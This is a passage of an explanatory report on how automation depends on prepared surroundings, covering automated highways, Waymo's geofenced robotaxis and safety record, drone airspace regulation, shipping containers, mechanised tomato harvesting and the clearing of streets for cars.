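The Transportation Research Board's review committee agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was far too short to choose a national system, and it criticised the government for asking the consortium both to evaluate automated highways and to promote them. The consortium had kept mixed traffic as an option, even though automated cars added little capacity in mixed traffic in its own models. Many state officials doubted that they could afford lanes reserved for automated cars or defend them politically.

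The safety argument for special roads was weaker than it sounds because automation would most likely have started on urban Interstates, which carried nearly 15 percent of US traffic but had only 5 percent of fatal crashes. The most optimistic of the early studies predicted 85 percent fewer crashes there. If fatal crashes fell by the same proportion, the country would have avoided about 4 percent of its total, or more if the new lanes also drew traffic away from more dangerous roads.

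### The deadlock

In *Look, Ma, No Hands!*, Wu (1997) quotes Terry Quinlan, a consortium manager, on the "chicken or the egg" dilemma that converted highways go to waste without automated cars, and the cars lose much of their advantage without converted highways.

The magnets cost 80 cents each and $5 to install, or about $10,000 per lane-mile, a twentieth of the highest estimate for guided roads in the 1950s. The obstacle was taking a lane away from everyone else. Suppose a highway has four full lanes, each carrying 2,000 cars an hour, and the state reserves one for platoons. If 5 percent of the cars are equipped, that lane carries 400 cars an hour, and the other 1,600 have to move into three lanes that are already full. Reserving the lane breaks even only when a quarter of all cars can use it. Until then, it makes congestion worse, and drivers have little reason to buy the equipment.

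A subsidy might get a country past that point, but the government would have to pay it for years while justifying a half-empty lane to people stuck beside it. In 1997 the consortium started looking at smaller uses, such as buses in maintenance yards and containers in terminals, where one owner can equip both the vehicles and the ground.

### Cars that bring their own equipment

Carnegie Mellon and Houston's transit authority showed the alternative at the same demonstration. They had equipped three cars and two buses to steer by a small camera behind the windscreen, using the lane markings already on the road. In 1995 one of the university's cars had travelled from Washington to San Diego and, according to Wu, had trouble on only about 50 miles. Ten of those miles were freshly paved and had too few markings.

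The self-contained car also relied on prepared roads, but governments had already paid to prepare them. The difficulty was enlarging the car's model to cover every situation it might meet. Todd Jochem, who worked on the cars, said that nobody could list them all, and he expected fully automated cars to take another 25 years.

From 2004 to 2007, the US defence research agency DARPA organised races that brought together laser scanners, detailed maps and software that could handle uncertain measurements. Google hired many of the people involved and began its own project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

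### A weaker kind of restriction

Waymo's cars, like other automated vehicles, are designed to work only within an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions that can include particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo maps the streets in advance, and software keeps the cars inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on that map. If conditions fall outside the domain during a trip, because of a flood for example, the car has to come to a safe stop without help from a driver.

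A geofence restricts the car more than its surroundings. It keeps the car inside a chosen area but, unlike a fence or a platform door, does not stop other people from walking, cycling or driving across its path. Cities had already cleared pedestrians from most of the roadway, which helps, but a child can still run out between parked cars. The company selects streets where its assumptions are likely to be true, but it has little power to make them true. Its safety case therefore depends mostly on how well the car copes with other people.

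A company can enlarge an operational design domain without asking anyone to rebuild a road, which gives it a practical advantage over a special lane. Waymo usually tests in a new city with a specialist on board, then gives driverless rides to employees only, and then opens the service to the public. In Dallas, it carried the public on ordinary streets before it began driverless tests on the freeways.

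By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Compton (2026) counts 14 cities with the service in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, but they drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

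The area is still small. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("4 million trips a month?"), range from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix. Twelve of the service areas total roughly 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.05 percent of the land in the contiguous United States. But coverage is growing quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion of about 650 square kilometres within a week in October.

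### Are the cars safer than people?

Where Waymo's cars drive, they crash much less often than people do. The best independent evidence is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers don't report, so comparing raw crash counts would be unfair to Waymo. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged which ones a person would normally have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 22 percent met this standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

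Those cars drove about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. People driving in the same four cities had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By chance alone, the count of 64 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 50 to 80, which would put the reduction between roughly 60 and 76 percent.

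Waymo's safety record varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a crash rate 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. A geofence can therefore affect the safety record as well as the service, and a company that expands from wide suburban roads to crowded streets should expect its advantage over human drivers to change.

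Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more driving. In September 2026 the company compared 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas with benchmarks for human drivers there, counting crashes regardless of fault. It reported 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. It also reported 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in reporting good results, but IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81 percent.

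Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. Its figures to March 2026 gave 94 percent, or 47 fewer, which implies about three crashes where people would have had 50. These counts are strong evidence of a large improvement, but they are too small to establish its exact size. The record on deaths alone is still short. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

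Robbins did not have this record in 2019, when he rejected comparisons between human drivers and cars that make opaque decisions. It does not give the kind of assurance that a sealed metro line does, because nobody has proved that a Waymo car will not hit a pedestrian. But on these numbers, a city that kept the cars out for lack of a proof would have more injuries as a result.

### The night the signals went out

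A crash rate averages over millions of mostly ordinary miles, so it can hide an assumption that rarely fails but, when it does, fails everywhere at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stalled at intersections and blocked traffic. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

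The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, as the law requires of human drivers. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it could go. Waymo later said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the surge in requests created a backlog.

Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and ten workers each handle one request a minute. The workers can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a power cut turns off traffic signals and 300 cars ask for help within a few minutes, the last one waits about half an hour. Ten workers are more than enough only if the cars need help independently of one another.

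The power cut also exposed the assumption that a stationary car is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a truck on a mine's private road, but a car that stops in a city intersection may delay a fire engine even if it hits nobody.

Waymo responded by expanding the model, sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic signals with less hesitation. The city could also change the environment by fitting more signals with backup batteries, which would help human drivers too.

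### Special roads return

Governments have started equipping roads again, though mostly to assist vehicles that can already drive themselves. In March 2025 Japan began giving automated trucks priority in one lane along about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weeknights. Roadside equipment warns the trucks about merging vehicles and obstructions. The authorities ask other drivers to keep out of the lane but do not ban them.

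This avoids much of the American deadlock. The lane already exists and has room to spare at night, so reserving it inconveniences other drivers little even if only a handful of trucks use it. Haulage companies also run the same routes repeatedly and are short of drivers, which gives them a reason to buy the trucks early. However, ordinary drivers are only asked to keep out of the lane, so a safety proof cannot assume that none of them are in it.

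China's government has gone further in paying for roadside equipment. In 2024 it chose 20 cities for trials of what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, in which cameras and other sensors at junctions send information to passing cars. A roadside sensor can detect a cyclist whom a bus hides from the car's own sensors. But carmakers also want to sell cars for streets without roadside sensors, so they have to build cars that can drive without them.

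Michigan's project on Interstate 94 is much smaller. In 2020, the state and a company called Cavnue announced a connected corridor of about 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor. They opened a three-mile pilot in 2024, with sensors on roadside poles and ordinary traffic still using the road.

### When each approach wins

Equipping the road is cheaper when many vehicles use a short stretch, and equipping the car is cheaper when a few vehicles use many roads. The United States has nearly nine million lane-miles of public road. At the 1997 price of $10,000 per lane-mile, installing magnets in all of them would cost almost $90 billion, even with no lanes reserved for automated vehicles. If the sensors and computers on a self-contained car cost $40,000, equipping Waymo's 4,000 cars would cost $160 million. But on a 100-mile truck route with one equipped lane each way, the magnets would cost $2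 million, or $10,000 per truck if 200 trucks used the route.

Ownership matters at least as much. A port, an airport or a haulage company with a fixed route can have the vehicles and the lane ready on the same day. A taxi service that collects people from their front doors could use a special lane for only part of each trip, so its cars would need their own sensors for the rest.

Self-contained cars have not delivered the extra capacity that the consortium wanted, because in mixed traffic they still have to leave room for human drivers. They could eventually make that gain possible. If people bought self-driving cars for other reasons, and those cars came to make up a quarter of the traffic on a busy highway, the state in the earlier example could reserve a lane for platoons without losing capacity. But Waymo's 4,000 cars are a tiny fraction of the more than 280 million vehicles registered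 in the United States.

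## How are uncrewed aircraft moving out of reserved airspace?

Regulators are letting uncrewed aircraft out of reserved airspace in stages, each based on a different assumption about other aircraft. In reserved airspace, regulators assume there are no other aircraft. In later stages, they assume that few aircraft come near, that all of them transmit their positions, or that the drone can detect them without help. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Concept of Operations* (2026), drones that fly out of their pilots' sight still do so mainly in reserved airspace, apart from flights close to structures.

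### Why drones got airspace of their own

Much of the lower sky has no radar coverage, and pilots there avoid collisions largely by looking out of the window, a practice called "see and avoid". It needs no equipment, so a glider or balloon can often fly legally without a transmitter. A drone has nobody on board to look out. Its pilot can watch the surrounding sky from the ground while the drone is nearby, but not when it is ten kilometres away, which regulators call flight "beyond visual line of sight".

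British trials began by keeping other traffic out of the drone's airspace because of the "unmitigated risk of mid-air collision with other aircraft", as quoted in FlightGlobal. The usual method is a temporary danger area, a block of airspace with published heights and times. While it is active, the drone's operator can assume that no other aircraft is inside.

Nothing physically stops someone from flying a drone into a danger area. In January 2025 the authorities closed the airspace around the Palisades fire in Los Angeles to everything except firefighting aircraft. A man launched a small drone from a car park to look at the damage and lost sight of it about 2.5 kilometres away, and it hit a water-dropping plane. The plane landed safely with a hole in its wing and was out of service for days.

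The UK has also tried a looser arrangement, the temporary reserved area. The CAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* describes how an air traffic service manages the area under agreed rules, which can require every aircraft to use a radio or a transponder. Such rules are a form of admission control, much like the tracking of every vehicle in a driverless mine. Amazon, Wing, Matternet and the police air service have projects of this kind, according to sUAS News' *CAP 3266 Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

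Both arrangements need a formal airspace change and restrict other pilots. The CAA's *Airspace Architecture for Future Operations* (2026) accepts that segregation has kept trials safe but concludes that it "does not scale". Suppose an operator reserves a hospital delivery route 20 kilometres long and two kilometres wide for eight hours a day. Four 20-minute flights would use it for a sixth of that time, but other pilots would lose 40 square kilometres of low-level airspace for all eight hours. Without overlaps, 500 such routes would cover about 8 percent of the UK's land area.

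### Flying where other aircraft rarely go

A drone inspecting a railway can fly so close to the track that a light aircraft would risk hitting the ground or the wires before it hit the drone. The UK calls such places "atypical air environments". The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in an Atypical Air Environment* (2025) gives as examples the space within 100 feet of a building, within 50 feet of a road, railway or power line, and up to 50 feet above private property. The operator doesn't have to close any airspace, because other aircraft already tend to avoid the structure.

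Crewed aircraft are now assumed to be rare, but the CAA warns that nobody can guarantee there will be none. Police, ambulance and military helicopters can land without permission, and electricity companies fly along their power lines. Private pilots can use any suitable field without telling anyone or carrying a transmitter. The CAA therefore normally expects the drone to carry a strobe light, a position transmitter and a system that keeps it inside its planned volume. The operator must also publish a notice of the flight and contact local flying clubs and emergency services.

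A notice alone is a weak safeguard. In October 2025 a weather balloon hit the windscreen of a United Airlines jet at 36,000 feet over Utah, and flying glass cut one of the pilots. WindBorne, which launched the balloon, had filed a notice and was sharing the balloon's live position with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Flying close to structures also creates a risk of hitting them. That same month, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same construction crane in Arizona. A crane can appear on a route overnight. The CAA's policy covers only the risk of hitting other aircraft, and the CAA acknowledges that some risks to people on the ground will probably increase near structures.

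### A SORA calculation

UK and European regulators assess many of these flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. It grades the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft separately, then combines the two grades.

Suppose a drone up to three metres across flies over land with just under 500 people per square kilometre, and a crash would sweep 65 square metres. The expected number of people hit per crash is about

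500 × 65 / 1,000,000 = 0.0325.

If every hit were fatal, keeping deaths below one per million flight hours would allow one crash every 32,500 hours. SORA simplifies such calculations into a table, which puts this flight in ground risk class 5. A good enough parachute can lower the class by one, so with the parachute the flight is in class 4. A tenfold rise in population density generally raises the class by one.

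The air risk class runs from a, the lowest, to d. Every class except a limits the "risk ratio", which is the risk of collision when the drone uses its avoidance system divided by the risk without it. SORA uses the air and ground risk classes together to set a level of assurance from I to VI. A higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone, its operator and its crew. The ground risk class is 4 throughout this table.

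| Where the drone flies | Air risk class | Highest risk ratio allowed | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated or atypical airspace | a | No requirement | III |
| Uncontrolled airspace over countryside, below 500 feet | b | 0.66 | III |
| Controlled airspace over countryside, below 500 feet | c | 0.33 | IV |
| Close to a major airport | d | 0.1 | VI |

Moving a drone from reserved airspace to open countryside doesn't change the overall level here, but the drone must then prevent at least a third of the collisions that would otherwise happen. Near a major airport, it must prevent nine in ten.

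These starting classes depend on the type of airspace, not on how many aircraft use it, so a valley that crop-spraying planes use every morning could be more dangerous than its class indicates. Operators can submit a study of local traffic to argue for a different class. The next version of SORA is meant to include quantitative methods for this, which the UK does not yet accept.

### Making every aircraft visible

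Drones detect other aircraft mainly by receiving their broadcasts. An aircraft with a system called ADS-B works out its position by satellite and transmits it at least once a second. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight by December 2025, and that most relied on receiving ADS-B. One drone operator told GAO that its drones could detect transmitting aircraft a few miles away.

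This works only if the other aircraft transmits. If a share p of the aircraft a drone meets are transmitting, and the drone avoids those with probability d, the risk ratio is

R = 1 − pd.

When d is 0.95, the drone meets the limit for class b if 36 percent of the aircraft transmit. Class c requires 71 percent and class d requires 95 percent. Voluntary transmission might be enough over quiet countryside, but in busier airspace nearly all aircraft must transmit unless the drone can detect the others another way.

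The CAA doubts that enough pilots will fit compatible transmitters voluntarily. Its *Consultation on a Proposed Electronic Conspicuity Mandate in the UK* (2026) proposes making them compulsory below about 10,000 feet for civil aircraft that don't already have to carry ADS-B, and for most drones flying beyond visual line of sight. Military aircraft would be exempt, and the CAA has not decided about police and emergency flights. The consultation closed in September 2026. The British Gliding Association's *Electronic Conspicuity Mandate Consultation* (2026) supports electronic visibility in principle but opposes compulsory ADS-B for all private flying. FLYER's *Mandatory ADS-B on the way for UK general aviation* reports that paraglider and hang-glider pilots object to the equipment's cost, weight and power needs.

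Even if all crewed aircraft had to transmit ADS-B, drones could still fail to detect some of them. GAO notes that hills block the signals and that some military and police flights may switch their transmitters off. A portable transmitter's signal can also weaken depending on where the pilot mounts it in the cockpit. Jamming satellite navigation could make every aircraft in an area disappear from a drone's receiver at once. The FAA generally bars certain drones from transmitting ADS-B themselves, partly because large numbers of them could saturate its frequencies. The UK avoids some of this congestion by giving drones a different frequency from crewed aircraft.

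### Europe's U-space

The European Union's U-space combines visible aircraft with automated traffic management. Its rules took effect in January 2023. A member state designates a volume of airspace after assessing the risks, and drones inside must use digital services that identify them, warn of restrictions and nearby traffic, and authorise each flight. The authorisation service checks that a new flight plan doesn't conflict with one it has already approved. Line 14 of the Paris metro keeps its trains apart on the same principle, but a drone is less tightly confined to its route than a train because strong wind can blow it off course.

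Crewed aircraft may still enter U-space airspace. Where air traffic controllers manage the airspace, they can close part of it to drones while a helicopter passes through. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft has to continuously transmit its position to the U-space services. Europe accepts cheaper alternatives to a certified ADS-B transmitter, including devices that use the mobile phone network.

U-space closes an area to aircraft that do not transmit their position but leaves it open to others. Before operators can benefit, a state has to designate each volume of airspace and companies have to provide the services there. Few states had designated any by the end of 2024, almost two years after the rules took effect.

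### Who must give way?

In the United States, by contrast, the FAA proposed rules in August 2025, called Part 108, that would replace individual waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. The rules would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, and generally keep them within 400 feet of the ground.

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that Part 108 would give drones priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was transmitting its position, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, taking off from or landing at any airport or heliport, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

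The FAA considered requiring every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to transmit, but rejected the idea because of the cost. It plans instead to approve a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry to keep their right of way. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right-of-way rules, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on those rules.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) objects that pilots cannot give way to something they can't see. AOPA (2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled aircraft flying near airports and estimated a pilot's chance of spotting a small hobby drone at well under 10 percent. If similar odds applied elsewhere, relying on pilots to give way would leave more than 90 percent of the collision risk, which would not meet even SORA's loosest limit. Many drones would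 not appear on a pilot's ADS-B receiver either. General Aviation News (2025) quotes an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis that drones will not transmit ADS-B under the proposal.

AOPA's argument is strongest where neither aircraft can detect the other. In that case, a right-of-way rule settles who was at fault after a collision but does little to prevent one, though it could reduce collisions indirectly by encouraging pilots to buy transmitters. An advisory committee proposed a similar rule in 2022, and the FAA itself told GAO that the proposal overlooked the limited ability of some low-flying aircraft to give way.

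AOPA also disputes the idea that few crewed aircraft fly below 500 feet, pointing to crop sprayers, seaplanes, power-line inspection aircraft and emergency helicopters. It wants every drone covered by Part 108 to detect aircraft that don't transmit their position, and thinks drone operators, as the newcomers, should pay for this. The proposal would require such detection only around busy airports and over the most densely populated areas.

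Drone companies disagree about detection equipment. Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, reports that Amazon wants all drones under Part 108 to carry equipment that doesn't depend on other aircraft, partly because it also detects birds, kites and unexpected obstacles. Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, opposes a general requirement because of the added weight and complexity. The Commercial Drone Alliance wants drones to keep giving way to crewed aircraft that transmit, but would require all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry a transmitter. Each group's position serves its own interests, since Amazon already flies with such equipment and private pilots would rather not buy more.

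The dispute was still open in early December 2026. The White House had been reviewing the final rule since July 10. On December 3, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had until December 7 to issue it.

### Detecting aircraft that do not transmit

A drone that can "detect and avoid" any aircraft, the machine equivalent of "see and avoid", needs much less from its surroundings. GAO describes three sensors that don't depend on the other aircraft's equipment. Cameras can watch in all directions but confuse aircraft with birds and work less well in cloud. Microphones can recognise engines and propellers, but wind and road traffic interfere with them. Ground radar works at night, but it may have a short range and is hard to move, so it limits the drone to one area.

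Range matters because the two aircraft can approach each other quickly. If a helicopter at 60 metres per second meets a drone at 20 metres per second head-on, the gap closes by 80 metres every second. A camera that detects the helicopter at 1,200 metres gives the drone 15 seconds. If the drone takes three seconds to confirm the danger and ten to descend 40 metres, it gets out of the way with two seconds to spare. Detecting the helicopter at 800 metres gives it ten seconds, which is not enough. A transmission received from five kilometres away gives it about a minute.

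A drone that stops and hovers may still be in a helicopter's path, so stopping doesn't prevent a collision the way it does with a robot arm. The drone has to move out of the way, and it can descend safely only if the ground below is clear.

Combining sensors helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a drone that relies on ADS-B has a risk ratio of 0.3 because many aircraft don't transmit. Adding a camera that prevents 70 percent of the remaining collisions would reduce the ratio to 0.09, which is low enough for class d. The camera would still work if satellite signals were jammed, but it would not work in fog, and the ratio would return to 0.3. Extra sensors also make the drone heavier, so it does more damage if it hits something.

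The UK therefore plans to open the most orderly airspace first. heliguy's *UK CAA publishes updated Future of Flight BVLOS drone roadmap* lists 2027 for drones in reserved areas with special entry conditions, 2028 for controlled airspace without a temporary reservation, and a later date for longer flights through uncontrolled airspace. In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers already know about much of the traffic, so the drone doesn't have to detect all of it itself. Unmanned Airspace reports that the riskiest flights will need both approved detect-and-avoid systems and compulsory transmitters on all aircraft, and that such detect-and-avoid systems are not yet widely available for routine commercial use. The CAA would still allow temporary segregation for particularly risky activities.

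## What must be standardised first, and who bears the cost?

Automation often has to wait until somebody makes the objects around the machine uniform, and people who don't own the machine can end up paying for much of that work. British glider pilots, for example, may soon have to buy transmitters so that other people's drones can detect them. Container cranes and tomato harvesters also depended on changes to the things around them, and both have been in use long enough for us to see who gained and who paid.

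### A box that any crane can lift

A crane can stack shipping containers without working out how to grip each one, because every container has a steel casting with holes at each corner. The crane lowers a frame with four pins, which enter the holes in the top corners and turn 90 degrees to lock. On every 40-foot container, the centres of these holes are 11,985 mm apart along the length and 2,259 mm apart across the width. The crane handles a container of shoes the same way as one of engine parts, apart from the difference in weight.

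In the 1950s and 1960s each company had its own container design. In the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018), the historian Marc Levinson gives lengths of 33 feet for Pan-Atlantic, 24 feet for Matson and 16 feet 8 inches for the Australian ship Kooringa. Some containers had slots for forklifts and others had eyes for hooks. Some would collapse at the bottom of a stack. The New York Central Railroad wanted a container that its rival could not carry, to keep its customers from switching.

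Agreement took years because each company wanted the others to change. Egyedi, in *The Standardized Container*, traces the American sizes largely to road and rail regulations. A committee started work in 1958 and considered a length of 35 feet, based on the longest trailer then legal in every state. It dropped that length after several states began to allow 40 feet, and in 1961 it settled on 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. Sea-Land (formerly Pan-Atlantic) and Matson still carried 70 percent of US container traffic in 1965, mostly in other sizes. They successfully lobbied to stop the government from favouring the new sizes.

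The corner fittings raised a different problem, because Sea-Land held the patent on the best-known design, created by the engineer Keith Tantlinger. Sea-Land's founder, Malcom McLean, let everyone use the patent for free. ANSI (2011) reports that ISO approved a version of the design in June 1967.

The first automated container terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993, 26 years after the container standard. The standard alone was not enough, since terminals also needed better computers and sensors. But according to Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis, automated terminals build their equipment and information systems around the container as a standard unit. Without a standard container, every crane would need a way to grip and support each company's design.

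### A tomato for the machine

In 1949 the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the University of California, Davis, set out to mechanise the picking of tomatoes for canning. Their harvester cut off the whole plant at the ground and shook the fruit loose. The historian Carolyn de la Peña (2013) describes a decade of failures. Some tomatoes burst against the blades, others clung to the vine until the shaker pulped them, and some got through the machine but collapsed under the weight of fruit in the bin.

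Hanna had to learn to "look at a plant mechanically", which made flavour and appearance secondary. In 1959 the pair found a variety, VF-145, whose thick skin and oval shape let it survive the machine.

As well as selecting for toughness, Hanna chose plants that set their fruit at about the same time, because the machine destroys the plant and can harvest it only once (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010). Human pickers went through a field three or four times and left unripe fruit for later. If only 60 percent of the crop is ripe on the best day, a single pass wastes the other 40 percent.

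Canneries and farms had to change too. The economist Philip Martin, writing for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which campaigns for lower immigration, describes how canneries switched from 50-pound boxes to 12.5-ton truckloads. At four cents a pound, a grower lost $2 when a cannery rejected a box but $1,000 when it rejected a truckload. Government-run stations began taking random samples so growers did not have to trust the cannery's judgement. Production also moved towards Fresno, which had flat land and steady irrigation.

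Machines picked about 1 percent of the tomato crop in 1963 and 95 percent in 1968. The bracero programme, which had brought seasonal workers from Mexico, ended in 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no detectable effect of its ending on US farm wages, partly because farms adopted machines and changed crops. But tomato growers could respond so quickly only because a tomato plant suited to machine picking already existed.

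### Who gained from the harvester?

Picking a ton of tomatoes by hand took 5.3 hours of labour, according to *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman, 2012). The early harvester, with 12 people riding on it to sort the fruit, cut this to 2.9 hours. Electronic sorters arrived in the mid-1970s, and the figure eventually fell to 0.4 hours. Growers had needed uniform plants to start using the machine, and engineers later made it better at handling the remaining variation.

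A harvester cost at least $50,000, which only a large farm could justify. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, reports that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to 600 in 1973. The economist Alain de Janvry and colleagues found a much smaller fall, from 1,072 in 1964 to 845 in 1975. In their count, the average grower's tomato acreage rose from 132 to 354, so both sources show that tomato farming became more concentrated, but they differ on how many farmers gave it up.

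The effect on jobs is also disputed. Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* quotes a department head who says growth in field work, transport and processing more than made up for the losses. The university developed the machine, so it has a reputation to defend. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* (Charlton, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) treats the overall effect as unknown.

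Huffman's figures at least rule out a recovery in harvesting jobs. California produced 3 million tons in 1965, which would have taken about 16 million hours to pick by hand. In 2010 it produced 12 million tons, but at 0.4 hours a ton the harvest took under 5 million hours. Any new jobs must have been in other work, such as canning, and the pickers who lost their jobs did not necessarily get them.

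Society as a whole probably came out well ahead. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated a gross return of about 1,000 percent on the research spending, and a net return that would have stayed highly favourable even if the pickers had been compensated for their lost wages. The pickers received no compensation because, according to Schmitz and Seckler, they had no organisation to demand it.

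The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* reports that US dockworkers' contract apparently allows some automated equipment only if paid jobs come with it. A January 2025 agreement extends that contract for six years. Bargaining power seems to have influenced who got compensation more than the size of the loss did.

### Orchards and buildings for robots

Fruit growers still have to rearrange their plants before machines can pick the fruit. Charlton and colleagues describe a robot that picked an apple every second, while a worker on a platform took about 1.5 seconds. The trees grew on V-shaped trellises, and people had pruned them to a depth of about 25 cm and thinned the apples to single fruits. In an ordinary orchard, the robot would have had to find apples behind leaves and separate them from clusters.

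The cost of replanting can delay the adoption of a machine that already works. One method of harvesting raisins by machine lets the grapes dry on the vine, but it requires new vines and trellises at $13,994 per acre. It reduces harvest labour from about 38 hours per acre to 18, including later clearing. At $15 an hour, the labour savings alone would take more than 45 years to cover that cost. The method pays because it also doubles the yield. Even so, it covered only about 9 percent of California's raisin acreage in 2017, roughly 50 years after its invention.

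Thomas Bock, a specialist in construction robotics at the Technical University of Munich, applies the same idea to buildings and calls it robot-oriented design. Architects and engineers redesign the components and the building process so that robots can handle them. Suppose a robot can place a wall panel to within 10 mm, but the bolts allow an error of only 2 mm. A tapered joint that guides the panel over the last 15 mm lets the same robot install it. Bock also favours moving interior fittings into plug-in modules assembled in a factory, away from the weather and clutter of a building site.

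### Costs outside the machine's budget

Standardisation reduces variety, and the price of the machine does not include that loss. Winner describes the new tomatoes as hardier and less tasty. The loss of taste may matter little in ketchup, but nearly identical plants share the same weaknesses, so one new disease could destroy a whole field.

An early standard can also be very hard to change. In 1963 the Dutch delegation to ISO wanted containers to be 2,500 mm wide instead of the American eight feet (2,438 mm). The Americans, British and Japanese objected, mainly because of their road regulations, and would accept the extra width only if the maximum length fell to 30 feet. The Europeans preferred a 40-foot length to the extra 62 mm of width, so they accepted the American width.

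The extra 62 mm in the Dutch proposal would have made just enough room for two standard European pallets end to end. Together they need 2,400 mm, and a typical ISO container is about 2,350 mm wide inside. By 1993, 95 percent of the world's containers had the eight-foot (2.44-metre) width. Europe now also uses containers 2.55 metres wide, but manufacturers could widen only the box, not the spacing of its lifting points. UIRR's *The intermodal assets* explains that the upper corner fittings are still 2.44 metres apart so that standard lifting equipment fits.

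Egyedi nevertheless argues that a standard like this can make a transport system more flexible, because everything except the box can change. A railway, for example, can redesign its wagons without consulting any shipping line, as long as they still carry the same box.

### Clearing the streets for cars

People may have to adapt as well as objects. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how pedestrians, pushcart vendors and children at play all used American streets in the early 1900s. By 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, three quarters of them pedestrians, according to Norton's interview in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

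One possible remedy was to restrict the machine. In Cincinnati that year, 42,000 people signed a petition to require a device that would limit cars to 25 mph. The motor industry campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. According to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, wanted to persuade people instead that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

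Laws alone had not kept pedestrians out of the way, so motorists' groups turned to ridicule. They popularised the word "jaywalker" for anyone who crossed a street in the old way, a "jay" being an ignorant country person. By 1930 Americans routinely used the word for behaviour that had once been beyond reproach, according to the University of Virginia (2006).

The campaign to keep people off the roadway meant that pedestrians had to walk farther and children lost a place to play, and the price of a car reflected neither loss. The roadway still did not become a closed setting, since drivers killed more than 7,000 American pedestrians in 2023. But developers of self-driving cars can now expect most people to stay on the pavement, partly because of that campaign, which ended almost a century ago.

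### Local knowledge and freedom to refuse

Simplifying a place can also damage it in ways its planners do not notice. The political scientist James C. Scott argues this in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), starting with German forests. In the late 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to calculate their expected timber yield. Mixed woodland was hard to measure, so they replaced it with rows of same-age spruce. The first generation grew well on soil that the old forest had enriched, but the second often did badly, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the timber accounts had left out.

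Scott calls this making a place "legible", which means reducing it to the features that an outsider can record and control. Doing this destroys what he calls metis, the practical knowledge people gain by working somewhere for years. Written rules never contain all of this knowledge, which is why workers can nearly stop a factory by following its rules exactly. An operator may hear that a bearing is wearing out. If the owner automates the line without asking the operator, nobody installs a sensor to detect the wear, and the operator is no longer there to notice it.

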